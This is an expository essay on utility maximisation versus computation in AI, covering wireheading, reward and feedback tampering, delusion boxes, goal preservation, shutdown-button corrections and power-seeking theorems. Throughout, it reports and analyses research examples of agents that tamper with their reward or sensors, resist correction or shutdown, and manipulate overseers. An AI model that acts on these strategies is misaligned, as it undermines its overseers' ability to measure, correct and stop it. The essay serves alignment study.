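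During this search, the program selects moves for both sides, using the same f to find the move that would raise the score most and the replies that would lower it most. It plays only one of the moves it selects, a move for White.

The score of the current position may also fall while the program is playing well. Shannon warned that f is unreliable in the middle of an exchange. If White captures a queen and Black is about to capture White's queen in return, White is nine points ahead for only one move. A program that looks several moves ahead ignores such temporary gains and gives up a piece if that leads to a better position later. It chooses moves by the score at the end of the sequences it examines, which may be very different from the current score.

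The same chess program can serve as an adviser or an agent. A player analysing a finished game can ask it to list the best moves, and a tournament operator can have it play them. Karnofsky made this point about IBM's Watson, which gave its answers aloud when it competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but could also display its top candidates with a score for each.

### A thermostat

A simple thermostat acts on a quantity without predicting anything. It turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. The equivalent for the water tank is a float valve, like the one in a toilet cistern. The float moves with the water level, opening the inlet as it sinks and closing it as it rises. The valve keeps the tank full, which the gauge cannot do, but it doesn't calculate u or compare actions.

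*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gave an early account of machines that act towards a goal. It called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards some final condition. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its movement leads to no final condition, even though people build clocks for a purpose. The torpedo works by negative feedback, meaning that its remaining distance from the target controls what it does next.

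Rosenblueth and colleagues divided feedback into predictive and non-predictive. An amoeba moves towards where the source it is reacting to is now, while a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be. Thermostats and float valves are non-predictive, like the amoeba.

Prediction matters when the consequences of an action change. Suppose a pipe below the tank has cracked, so that opening the valve would burst the pipe and drain the tank. An agent whose world model includes the crack leaves the valve shut. The float valve opens anyway, because it responds only to the water level. A heating thermostat connected to a cooler by mistake will likewise keep cooling a room that is already too cold.

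*Selection vs Control*, by Abram Demski, distinguishes selection, which the thermostat lacks, from control, which the adviser lacks. A selection process evaluates many options and can return to any of them, and only its final output matters. A control process gets only one path through the world, and every step matters. A chess program in a tournament is a controller with a selection process inside it. Demski considers this design the best known way to build very powerful controllers.

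Demski thinks that systems start to resemble agents before they contain an explicit search. A guided missile, for example, may use a simple world model to track its target, but it probably calculates its course from a formula without comparing alternatives, though Demski was not certain how real missiles work. Such a missile would predict and act without searching. A definition of acting to increase a quantity would therefore be too narrow if it required the system to calculate the utility of each option and pick the highest.

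### Where the distinction is a matter of degree

The distinction is clear in a program like Karnofsky's, where a reader can see from the code whether u selects an action and whether the program sends that action to a valve or displays it on a screen. Systems whose workings are harder to read need other tests, some of them formal.

How much the adviser affects the tank depends on the person reading the screen. Suppose a new caretaker keeps the valve shut unless the adviser recommends opening it, and follows that recommendation with probability q. With u, the adviser recommends opening the valve, and the tank will be full in an hour with probability 0.2 + 0.7q. With 1 − u, it recommends waiting, and the probability is 0.2. Reversing the utility function changes the chance of a full tank by 0.7q, which is zero if the caretaker ignores the screen and 0.7, the same as for the agent, if the caretaker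 always obeys.

Even the gauge can influence the tank in this way. If the caretaker opens the valve whenever the gauge prints 0, the two together work like a float valve, and replacing u with 1 − u will stop the caretaker from filling an empty tank. But here the caretaker selects the action, whereas the adviser has already selected one by the time the caretaker reads the screen.

Between 2016 and 2018, Google's data centres moved from an AI system that recommended cooling settings to one that applied them itself. Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that human operators checked and carried out the recommendations of the first system, which Google built with its AI laboratory DeepMind. The operators learned some useful practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment, but found that following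 its advice took too much effort. They asked whether the company could get similar savings without the manual work.

The later system controls the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, then selects the one predicted to use the least energy while meeting its safety constraints. Compared with the period before AI control, energy efficiency was 12% better at launch and around 30% better nine months later. A local control system still checks each action against its own constraints before implementing it, and the operators can take over at any time.

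The data centre operators' request is relevant to a disagreement between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to report by default, because practically all existing software can run as a tool. Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without asking anyone. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because getting human approval is not worth the effort. The operators' experience fits Yudkowsky's account, since they found that carrying out the advice took too much work.

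A related system for commercial buildings combines a gauge, a predictor and an agent. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants and apartments. Its reward is minus the energy that the cooling plant used in the last five minutes, and measuring this does not save any energy.

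The program uses neural networks to predict the energy use each action would lead to, along with 24 other quantities that must stay within limits. In reinforcement learning, estimating these values is called policy evaluation, and using them to choose better actions is called policy improvement. At each step, the program samples 100,000 permitted actions and discards any that seem likely to break a limit. It usually selects the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty, and sends it to the building. The building's management system can still modify the action before it reaches the equipment. Luo and colleagues compared the program with the existing rule-based controller by alternating between them from day to day. The program used about 9% less energy than the controller at one site and 13% less at the other.

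Collecting data can also make the distinction less clear. The adviser tests its options in a world model, so it can consider opening the valve without moving any water. If the model is poor, the adviser may have to open the real valve to find out what happens. Similarly, the program that Luo and colleagues tested sometimes selects an action partly because its predictions for that action are uncertain.

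Karnofsky's design avoids this by keeping the data fixed. If more data would help, the program can display a proposal for collecting it and leave the decision to a person. Karnofsky added that designers could let the program skip particular steps of human review once experience showed that those steps worked as intended. The program would then collect some of its data as an agent, but would still only report its conclusions.

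## Does a utility maximiser want the number itself to be high?

The agent in the water-tank example opens the valve because it predicts that this will probably fill the tank, and its utility function u assigns 1 to a full tank. But u is code on a computer, and a capable agent might find a way to change it. The agent always takes the action with the highest score, so whether it rewrites u to return a higher number depends on which version of u scores the rewriting.

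Researchers call this kind of shortcut wireheading, after an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. They implanted an electrode in the reward centre of a rat's brain and let the rat switch on the current with a lever. The rat kept pressing it and lost interest in food, water and sleep. An AI system wireheads if it raises a reward or score by interfering with the measurement instead of achieving what the measurement was for. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats this as a special case of reward hacking, which also includes exploiting a measure that works as designed but poorly reflects the designers' aim.

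*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the function that produces the score from tampering with the information that the function receives. The tank agent could rewrite u or tape a photograph of a full tank over its camera. A design that prevents one kind of tampering may still allow the other.

### Scoring an edit with the present function

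In 2011 Daniel Dewey contrasted two designs for an agent that maximises an expected value. A reward maximiser, such as AIXI, looks for futures in which it receives high rewards. An observation-utility maximiser applies its own utility function to each history that might follow from an action. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), quotes Dewey's explanation that such an agent evaluates these histories according to its current function, "not according to whatever utility function it may have in the future".

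Suppose the tank agent can open the valve, wait, or edit u so that it always returns 1,000. Editing u leaves the valve closed, so the tank will be full in an hour only if it rains.

| Action | Chance of a full tank | Score from the present u | Average number u will return in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the valve | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wait | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Edit u | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1,000 |

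An agent that scores outcomes with the present u opens the valve. An agent that maximises the future reported value makes the edit. Both compute expected values and take the argmax, and their code differs in a single line:

```
score of a = average of u_now(outcome of a)
score of a = average of u_later(outcome of a)
```

The agent that makes the edit is also a utility maximiser, but its utility function is about the contents of a register. The function stored as u determines those contents only until the agent makes the edit. A utility maximiser therefore tries to raise a number only if its utility function is about that number.

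Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, makes the same point with a chess robot that counts its wins in a register. If its utility function is the value in the register, the robot can stop playing chess and just add to the count. A robot whose utility function is the number of games won predicts that it would win fewer games if it changed itself to spend its time adding to the register, so it avoids making that change.

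Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s, ran into this kind of trouble. It searched for interesting discoveries and could rewrite its own rules for judging them. Yampolskiy recounts that Lenat would sometimes arrive in the morning to find that Eurisko had shut itself off. It had changed its rules to rate making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. Another time, a rule searched for highly rated rules and listed itself as one of their proposers, which gave it a very high rating.

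Lenat responded by moving the scoring code to where Eurisko could not modify it. Yampolskiy expects such barriers to work for weak systems but not for a superintelligent one, which could probably get round them. Omohundro also thinks a capable system would treat a barrier as a problem to solve. But an agent that scores changes with its present utility function has no reason to attack the barrier. Eurisko's old rules, which valued discoveries, would have given a low score to a night of doing nothing.

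### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau studied agents that can tamper with their inputs. In their set-up, a delusion box sits between the agent and the rest of the world, which they call the inner environment. The box transforms each observation from the inner environment before the agent receives it. Each action consists of something to do in the inner environment and a program for the box to run. At the start, the box passes observations on unchanged. The agent does not know in advance that the box exists, but it has explored enough to assign some probability P to the box's existence.

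Ring and Orseau asked which of their four agents would use the box. The reinforcement-learning agent's reward, a number between 0 and 1, arrives as part of each observation, so the agent can program the box to replace every reward with 1. Let r be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Then:

- Using the box is worth at least P, because the reward is 1 if the box exists.
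- Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1. This generously assumes the highest possible reward if there is no box.

The agent is certain to use the box once the first amount exceeds the second:

P > P × r + 1 − P

P × (2 − r) > 1

P > 1/(2 − r)

If honest work yields a reward r of 0.5, the agent uses the box by the time P passes two thirds. If r is 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91. The agent may well switch earlier, because the calculation strongly favours the alternative. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, adds that exploration can bring P as close to 1 as necessary, so a high reward from honest work only delays the switch. Trained agents can behave similarly. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents that could supply their own reward signal topped it up and left the task unsolved.

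The goal-seeking agent has no reward to overwrite, but its utility depends on a pattern in its observations, and the box can display that pattern. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. Suppose filling the tank takes five steps and showing a convincing series of images takes two. Filling the tank is then worth 2^−5, or 1/32, and using the box is worth P × 2^−2, or P/4, so the agent uses the box once P exceeds 1/8.

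The prediction-seeking agent gets its utility from predicting observations correctly, so it programs the box to show something easy to predict, such as the same image forever.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent keeps looking at the world. It prefers improbable histories, which the box cannot supply because the agent decides what the box displays. Suppose the environments containing a box have a total prior probability of 0.01, and the real environment has a prior of one in a billion. If the agent only watches the box, the probability of its history never falls below 0.01. Observing the world directly can bring it down towards one in a billion. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not consistently use the box. Their argument covers an agent that already knows its environment, and they expect one that has to learn to behave similarly.

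The box also affects how much accurate information each agent receives about its surroundings. The reinforcement-learning agent can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of each observation alone, so it still receives that information. Ring and Orseau compare this to human drug use, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they lose that information.

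Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. A reinforcement-learning agent with a working box already receives the highest possible reward at every step and can lose it only if something changes the code that runs the box. They argue that, in a simplified case, its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code.

Scoring every future with the present utility function is not enough to prevent wireheading. The goal-seeking agent does this and never edits the function, but it still ends up in the box because the function depends only on observations. Dewey answered that a well-designed function should account for the reliability of the sensors. A history contains the agent's actions as well as its observations, so a function of the whole history can give a low score to a history in which the agent covers its camera and the tank then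 appears full.

### Computing utility from a world model

Hibbard proposed a way to build such a function. The agent first infers a model of the environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of the model. In symbols:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Here h is the agent's history, q is the model that best explains it, and z is a possible sequence of the model's hidden states. The utility of a history is an average over what might have happened. If the agent tapes a photograph of a full tank over its camera, a utility function defined on the camera image returns 1. But under a model that includes the photograph, the chance of a full tank is still 0.2, so the utility is 0.2.

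Hibbard points out that people often judge their situation from a mental model rather than from current observation. While writing the paper, Hibbard could neither see nor hear the family dogs, but believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy.

In one of Hibbard's worked examples, a hidden variable behaves like a light that is randomly reset to on or off every fourth step and stays the same in between. The agent scores 1 whenever its guess at one step matches the light at the next. It can see the light through a sensor, but it can also overwrite the sensor's output. If it watches the light, it guesses right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. The agent leaves the sensor alone because if it kept overwriting the output, it would lose track of the light and average 0.5.

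This incentive depends on the world being unpredictable. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model can work out the light's state without looking. The agent then neither gains nor loses by overwriting the sensor.

Because the agent has to learn its model, this remedy requires the designer to write the utility function before knowing what variables the model will contain. Hibbard proposes writing the function in terms of specifications, such as descriptions, images or recordings, which an algorithm later matches to parts of the model. For example, to apply a function that returns 1 when John Smith is healthy, the agent must find both John Smith and a variable for his health in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or goes on exploring. If it later replaces its model, it may face the ontological crisis that de Blanc described.

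The model must also be accurate. If the tank agent's model treats the camera image as the water level, taping up the photograph raises the predicted water level, so the agent will do it. Hibbard (2013) accepts this dependence in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, but replies that an inaccurate model causes simpler and more serious failures. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may be shot while trying to dry their hair. This reply works for models that are generally inaccurate. It is less reassuring about a model that is accurate almost everywhere but wrong about the agent's own sensors, because an agent with that model could be very capable and still tape up the photograph.

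Hibbard supports the remedy with two small examples but acknowledges that they are not a proof for a broad class of agents. Everitt and colleagues make the same criticism.

### Why an agent would keep its utility function

An agent that scores edits with its present utility function will reject almost any change to that function, not just the one that returns 1,000. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books and is considering a change that would make it want to burn them. By its present standards, the change would lead to a worse future because there would be fewer books. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists preserving final goals among the aims that writers commonly suggest would be useful to agents with very different goals.

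In Yudkowsky's version of the argument, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to murder people. Gandhi refuses it because he does not want murders to happen and correctly predicts what the pill would do. In *AI Alignment*, a talk published by MIRI, Yudkowsky asked whether anyone could express this mathematically by describing an agent that pursues a utility function and therefore chooses to rewrite itself only into code that pursues the same function.

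There are exceptions even in the informal argument. Omohundro describes three:

- The utility function may refer to itself. An agent whose utility is the time it spends with a stored function of zero should set its stored function to zero.
- The function may take up so much memory that deleting parts the agent never expects to use is worthwhile.
- A change may influence other agents. An agent that gives itself a taste for costly revenge, and lets others see that it has done so, may deter them from attacking. Omohundro credits this case to Carl Shulman.

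In all three cases, the present function itself recommends the change.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) made the argument precise in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, every action includes a choice of the agent's utility function for the next step. They compare three kinds of agent, which differ in how they value an action. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores the future with its current function, but assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its current function, but predicts the actions that its modified self would choose.

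These differ in the tank example if the agent has to fill the tank two days in a row because a household uses the water overnight. Each day, opening the valve gives a 0.9 chance of a full tank and waiting gives 0.2. On the first day, the agent opens the valve either way and also decides whether to edit u. After the edit, every action would score 1,000, so the agent would have no reason to prefer any of them. Suppose it would then wait on the second day.

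| Agent | Total if it keeps u | Total if it edits u | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 | Edits u |
| Ignorant | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 | Keeps u |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general theorem for each row. The ignorant agent may damage itself by accident, because its calculation leaves out how the damage would affect its later choices. Designers who think of the agent as separate from its environment will typically build this kind. So to keep its goal, an agent must judge the future by its present utility function and foresee how a change to itself would affect its behaviour.

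Hibbard had already proved that an agent will not change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict improvement. The 2016 theorem drops that assumption and shows that a realistic agent whose initial policy is optimal will make only harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster, even if it breaks ties at random.

The theorem does not cover tampering with inputs. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug also lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. (Such bugs exist. In some versions of Super Mario, a player can run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves.) A realistic agent would not use the command, because its future self would stop trying to win. But if its utility function depends on the reward that the interface sends rather than on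 actual wins, it might keep that function and still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

Goal preservation is also a problem if the goal is wrong, because a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a mistake in u. If the designers intended u to change as the agent learned more about what they wanted, the agent may prefer to modify itself to stop learning.

Dewey's own proposal, the value learner, instead has a probability distribution over utility functions and updates it as evidence comes in, as *Value learners and wireheading* explains. It scores each possible future with the functions that would be probable if that future came about. Learning is part of the agent's fixed procedure, so it does not threaten the agent's goal. But the agent can sometimes score higher by manipulating the evidence. Suppose the tank's owner will announce tomorrow whether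 the tank should be full or empty, and the agent can achieve a full tank with probability 0.9 and an empty one with probability 0.8. If the agent takes the announcement at face value however it came about, it scores higher by persuading the owner to ask for a full tank. Everitt and colleagues call this feedback tampering.

The idea of judging changes by present values was long only theoretical. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested a practical version on learning systems in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. When a new experience brings a surprising reward, their program forecasts the policies that would result from learning from the experience and from ignoring it. It scores both policies with its current estimate of what is valuable, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

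In one task, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each diamond it delivers and −1 for each rock, but a switch changes the reward for each rock to 10, even though the designers still want diamonds. An ordinary learning agent exploited the switch, while the modified program rejected the experiences that would have taught it to do the same. Across four grid-based tasks and three with simulated robots, the modified program performed about as well as an agent trained on the reward the designers intended.

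Opryshko and colleagues helped the program with the hardest parts. They first trained it on data that contained no hacking, so that its present values were sound before it began to protect them. In another task, stepping on a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato plant, so the bucket acts as a small delusion box. For this task, they supplied a model of the world that stayed accurate when the program stepped on the bucket. The experiment supports the claim that judging changes by present values can protect a goal, but it does not show how an agent could learn such a model on its own.

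### The register inside the machine

Soon after Dewey's paper appeared, Curt Welch objected that the distinction would not hold in hardware. In *Learning What to Value* (Tyler, 2011), a newsgroup discussion of the paper, Welch argued that any real utility maximiser amounts to two machines, a calculator of expected value and a chooser that maximises the calculator's output. To the chooser, he said, the calculator is just another source of reward, and a sufficiently intelligent agent will realise that it can tamper with the calculator.

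The tank agent shows why this is wrong. Its chooser compares the numbers that the calculator produces now, one for each possible action. "Edit u" is one of those actions, and the unedited calculator gives it 0.2. The register would hold 1,000 only after the agent had chosen the edit, and the agent doesn't choose it because another action scores higher than 0.2. Welch's description fits a chooser that predicts the calculator's future output and maximises that. An engineer could build such a chooser, but an agent doesn't work that way just because its calculator is made of hardware.

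Welch was right that the calculator is part of the world, so a fault or an intruder could change it. The chooser also picks the plan with the highest score, whether or not that score is correct. If scoring some unusual plan triggers a bug that makes the calculator return 1,000, the agent will carry out that plan, even though it never tried to tamper with anything.

Tyler took a position between Dewey and Welch, doubting that all such systems would wirehead but thinking that the ones Dewey described probably would unless their designers took special care. Tyler also saw some advantage in putting the calculator inside the agent, because designers can then build in the goal directly instead of leaving the agent to work it out from an outside reward signal.

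Welch also doubted that practical AI would predict the outcomes of its actions, and expected it to repeat whatever had earned rewards in similar situations. Tyler replied that a system usually cannot know what reward to expect without predicting its future circumstances. Dewey's argument concerns agents that score predicted futures with a utility function, so it would not apply directly to any systems that work as Welch expected.

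### Imperfect prediction

Yampolskiy reviewed these arguments and concluded that wireheading remained unsolved for highly capable self-improving machines, although most researchers in the field believed that such machines would choose not to wirehead themselves. One of his reasons is that Gandhi knows exactly what the pill does, while a real agent has to analyse it and may get the analysis wrong. Yampolskiy argues that even if a machine judged the effects of changing itself correctly 99% of the time, it would go wrong as soon as it was turned on, because it would make trillions of decisions a second.

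If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is already 63% after 100 decisions. But the argument assumes that every decision is about self-modification, and most are not. A realistic agent that knows its own error rate can also count the risk against each change, since its present function gives a low score to futures in which a damaged successor neglects the tank. It would then leave its code alone unless it expected a large benefit from a change. Mistakes would be rarer but still possible. The theorem for realistic agents does not rule them out, because Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows what each modification will do.

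Yampolskiy also suggests that an agent that fully understands its own design may realise that its overall aim is to fulfil goals in general, and could then swap its goal for an easier one. This does not follow for an agent that scores futures with its present u. An observer might describe the agent as "fulfilling some goal or other", but u assigns utility to a full tank, and swapping goals leaves the tank at 0.2.

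### Temperature and thermometers

Even if an agent keeps its utility function and foresees the effects of its actions, its designer still has to write a function that refers to the world. Suppose a designer wants an agent to keep a room warm, and trains it to recognise success from examples. In every example the thermometer is accurate, so "the room is warm" and "the thermometer reads high" fit the data equally well. They differ only if someone does something unusual, such as holding a match under the thermometer, and a capable agent might be the first to do so. Yampolskiy thought binding the utility function to the state of the world was the right idea, but that it was not obvious how to do it.

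More instruments help to some extent. If a room has three thermometers, the simplest model of their readings probably contains a single variable that drives all three, and a specification could pick out that variable. But it could also pick out the average of the three readings by mistake, and then holding a lit match under any one thermometer would still raise the score.

Hibbard's other worked example shows that a utility function can refer to something the agent's sensors don't show. The environment has three hidden variables, and the agent observes only two of them. The observed pair repeats a cycle of seven patterns, which is too long for two on-off variables to produce alone, so the agent infers a third. The designer specifies "the environment variable that is not observed", and only the third variable fits. The agent's utility then depends on that variable, and the agent leaves its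 sensors alone because it needs them to track the variable. Hibbard concedes that the specification would fail if no variable, or more than one, fitted the description. Nobody has yet shown how to write a specification that reliably picks out the temperature of a room, rather than a reading of it, in a model an agent has learned from the real world.

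## What does maximising lead a capable system to do that computing does not?

In the Disney film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and the broom keeps fetching water until the workshop floods. Yudkowsky used the scene in a talk at Stanford University, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used it again in *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. Soares gives the broom a utility function of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The broom predicts the results of its possible actions and takes one with a high expected utility. Soares calls this step "sorta-argmax" because a real program may not have time to evaluate every action.

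A gauge with the same utility function as the broom prints 1 when the cauldron is full and never fetches any water. A more capable gauge only gives more accurate readings, while a more capable broom has more ways to fill the cauldron, including some that Mickey would hate.

### A bounded function with unbounded effort

The broom's utility can never exceed 1, and it gains nothing from an overflowing cauldron or a second full one. But it maximises expected utility, which here is the probability that the cauldron is full, and it can never be certain of that. Soares points out that a broom that is 99.9% sure will still use any spare resources to become a little surer. It might add more water in case the cauldron leaks, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim.

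Suppose one broom succeeds with probability 0.999, and each extra broom cuts the chance of failure to a tenth of what it was. A second broom raises the probability of success to 0.9999. If utility depends only on success, the gain of 0.0009 is enough reason to make the second broom, and the same reasoning applies to every broom after that. If each broom also reduces utility by 0.001, the second one is not worth making.

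| Brooms | Chance of a full cauldron | Utility at 0.001 per broom | Utility at 0.0001 per broom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.9989 |
| 2 | 0.9999 | 0.9979 | 0.9997 |
| 3 | 0.99999 | 0.99699 | 0.99969 |
| Number chosen | As many as possible if free | 1 | 2 |

The broom therefore stops in the right place only if the designer sets the penalty correctly and makes it cover everything an extra broom might damage. In Soares's sketch of what Mickey cares about, a flooded workshop scores −10 and a death scores −1,000,000, with many more terms that nobody has written down. If a second broom raises the chance of a flood by one percentage point, it lowers Mickey's expected score by 0.1, over a hundred times what it adds. A broom whose utility function leaves out floods will still make the second broom.

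Yudkowsky considered a general penalty that would spare the designer from listing every kind of damage. One version penalises an action according to how many things in the world it disturbs. This might work until the agent learns that, because of gravity, moving a hand accelerates the Moon very slightly. The agent then counts every action as disturbing everything, so all actions get the same penalty.

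Another version measures how far the world ends up from where it would have been if the agent had done nothing. An agent that cures cancer under this penalty has a reason to make sure the patients still die, so that the death statistics stay the same. The penalty may also fail to deter it from rearranging the atmosphere, because the weather is chaotic and even a small action would eventually have moved the air somewhere else.

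### Variables left out of the objective

Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, writes that a system optimising an objective that depends on only some of the variables it can affect "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may get a very bad result from a system that did exactly what they asked.

Maximising a utility function can change variables the function leaves out, because they are connected to the ones it includes. Suppose a courier robot's utility depends only on whether the parcel arrives on time. After allowing for crashes that would delay the parcel, the probability of arriving on time is 0.95 at 30 miles an hour, 0.96 at 60 and 0.961 at 90. To maximise its utility, the robot drives at 90. Going from 60 to 90 raises the probability by only 0.001, but the utility function gives no weight to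 the added danger to pedestrians, so even a tiny gain outweighs it.

Russell wrote "often", but *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that even this claim is not obviously true if the variables in the objective only need to take plausible values. A factory that has to make an ordinary number of widgets may have no reason to do anything unusual. But even an ordinary goal, such as a full cauldron, can lead the broom to extremes, because they make the outcome more certain.

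*AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that a system would probably push variables to extremes only if it knew its environment perfectly, which no real system does. Uncertainty does make some extreme actions less attractive. A courier that is unsure of its brakes will slow down, because a crash would delay the parcel. But it is being careful about the parcel rather than pedestrians. Uncertainty can also give an agent more reason to keep spare equipment.

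### Resources, continued operation and an unchanged goal

Some actions would help with almost any objective, so an agent could have a reason to take them without desiring power or fearing death. Extra brooms make a full cauldron more likely, and extra money or computing power would help a courier or a chess program. If Mickey switches a broom off halfway, the cauldron stays half full, and if he gives it a new goal, it will probably neglect the cauldron. A realistic agent therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off and to keep its utility function.

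An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with something else. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that certain instrumental goals would be useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He called this idea instrumental convergence.

Yudkowsky and Soares both discuss giving the broom a suspend button. While the button is off, the broom gets a utility of 1 for a full cauldron. Once Mickey presses it, the broom gets 1 for being suspended instead. If the broom expects 0.999 from filling the cauldron and 1 from being suspended, it has a reason to trick Mickey into pressing the button. If suspension looks less reliable than filling the cauldron, it has a reason to keep him away from the button.

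One possible fix is to add a correction to the utility of being suspended, so that the broom expects the same utility whether the button is on or off:

correction = best expected utility from filling − best expected utility from suspending

In this case the correction is 0.999 − 1 = −0.001, and both button settings are worth 0.999, so the broom no longer gains by influencing Mickey. But suppose it can build a second broom that ignores the button. This raises the chance of a full cauldron to 0.9999 and makes full suspension impossible, so the best expected utility from suspending falls to 0. The correction is now 0.9999 − 0 = 0.9999. With the button on, the broom gets 0 + 0.9999, the same as with the button off. The broom therefore gains 0.0009 by building the second one, whether or not Mickey presses the button.

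The broom acts as if Mickey will never press the button. Soares wanted a design that lets people switch the goal, gives the system no reason to influence the switch, and gives it a reason to keep the switch working. The correction achieves the first two aims but not the third, and Soares knew of no method that achieved all three.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The broom is one example, and critics of instrumental convergence suspect that such examples project human ambitions onto machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) therefore examines what the best policies have in common across many reward functions. Its agents move around an environment with a finite number of states, each with a fixed reward.

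In one small example, an agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter one on the right, and it can never go back. If it aims only to maximise its long-run average reward, it will look for a good state to stay in. It can stay forever in any of four states: the shutdown state, one state in the left room and two in the right room. It can also alternate between two states in the left room.

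If any four different rewards are shuffled among the four states where the agent can stay, shutdown gets the highest reward in a quarter of the arrangements. In the other three quarters, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown. The option of alternating on the left can only make shutdown less attractive. Turner and colleagues had proved that avoiding shutdown is better in at least half of the arrangements. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, raised the figure to at least three quarters.

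These theorems define "most reward functions" by considering every way of reassigning a reward function's rewards to the states. A claim holds for most reward functions if, whichever function we start with, at least as many reassignments support the claim as oppose it. The proof pairs each reassignment in which shutting down beats going right with one in which going right is better, by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state on the right.

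Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (V(s) − R(s))

Here R(s) is the reward for the present state s, V(s) is the most reward the agent can expect from s onwards, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The average is over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward the agent already gets for being in s. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent gets one random reward forever. A state in the right room has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such rewards.

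They prove that, for most reward functions, a state has at least as much power as another if its set of options contains a copy of the other's. Under some further conditions, moving towards the larger set is also optimal for most reward functions. In many environments, being shut down leaves the agent with only one option, so agents that maximise their average reward tend to avoid it. In the video game *Pac-Man*, for example, a player who survives can do far more than one who has just died. The 2022 paper suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes immediate death the best choice.

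However, the optimal move can be one that leads to less power. In another of their examples, one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The move to the less powerful state is optimal with probability 2/3, because going through the other is usually a detour.

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Their theorems cover agents that see the whole state of their environment and always act optimally, while real systems usually do neither. Turner and colleagues also write that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Computing a state's power is harmless in itself, and software for these small environments can do it for every state without seeking power.

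### Thorstad's criticism

Many people find money useful for their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad uses this example to separate several claims that are often conflated in arguments about instrumental convergence. He distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that many agents would pursue it. A stronger claim is that many agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The case for an existential risk from power-seeking AI needs this last claim, and Thorstad argues that the theorems do not establish it.

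In the weak sense of "power" used here, an agent has more power when it is better placed to achieve its goals, which might be saving whales or drinking green tea. An agent can even gain power in this sense by shutting itself down, if its reward for being shut down is high enough.

Thorstad also thinks the counting argument depends too much on how we describe the environment. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than either room, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. If that prediction is right, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. It may instead be wrong because the sheep-counting states are all much alike, but then the number of states is not a good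 guide to what an agent would do.

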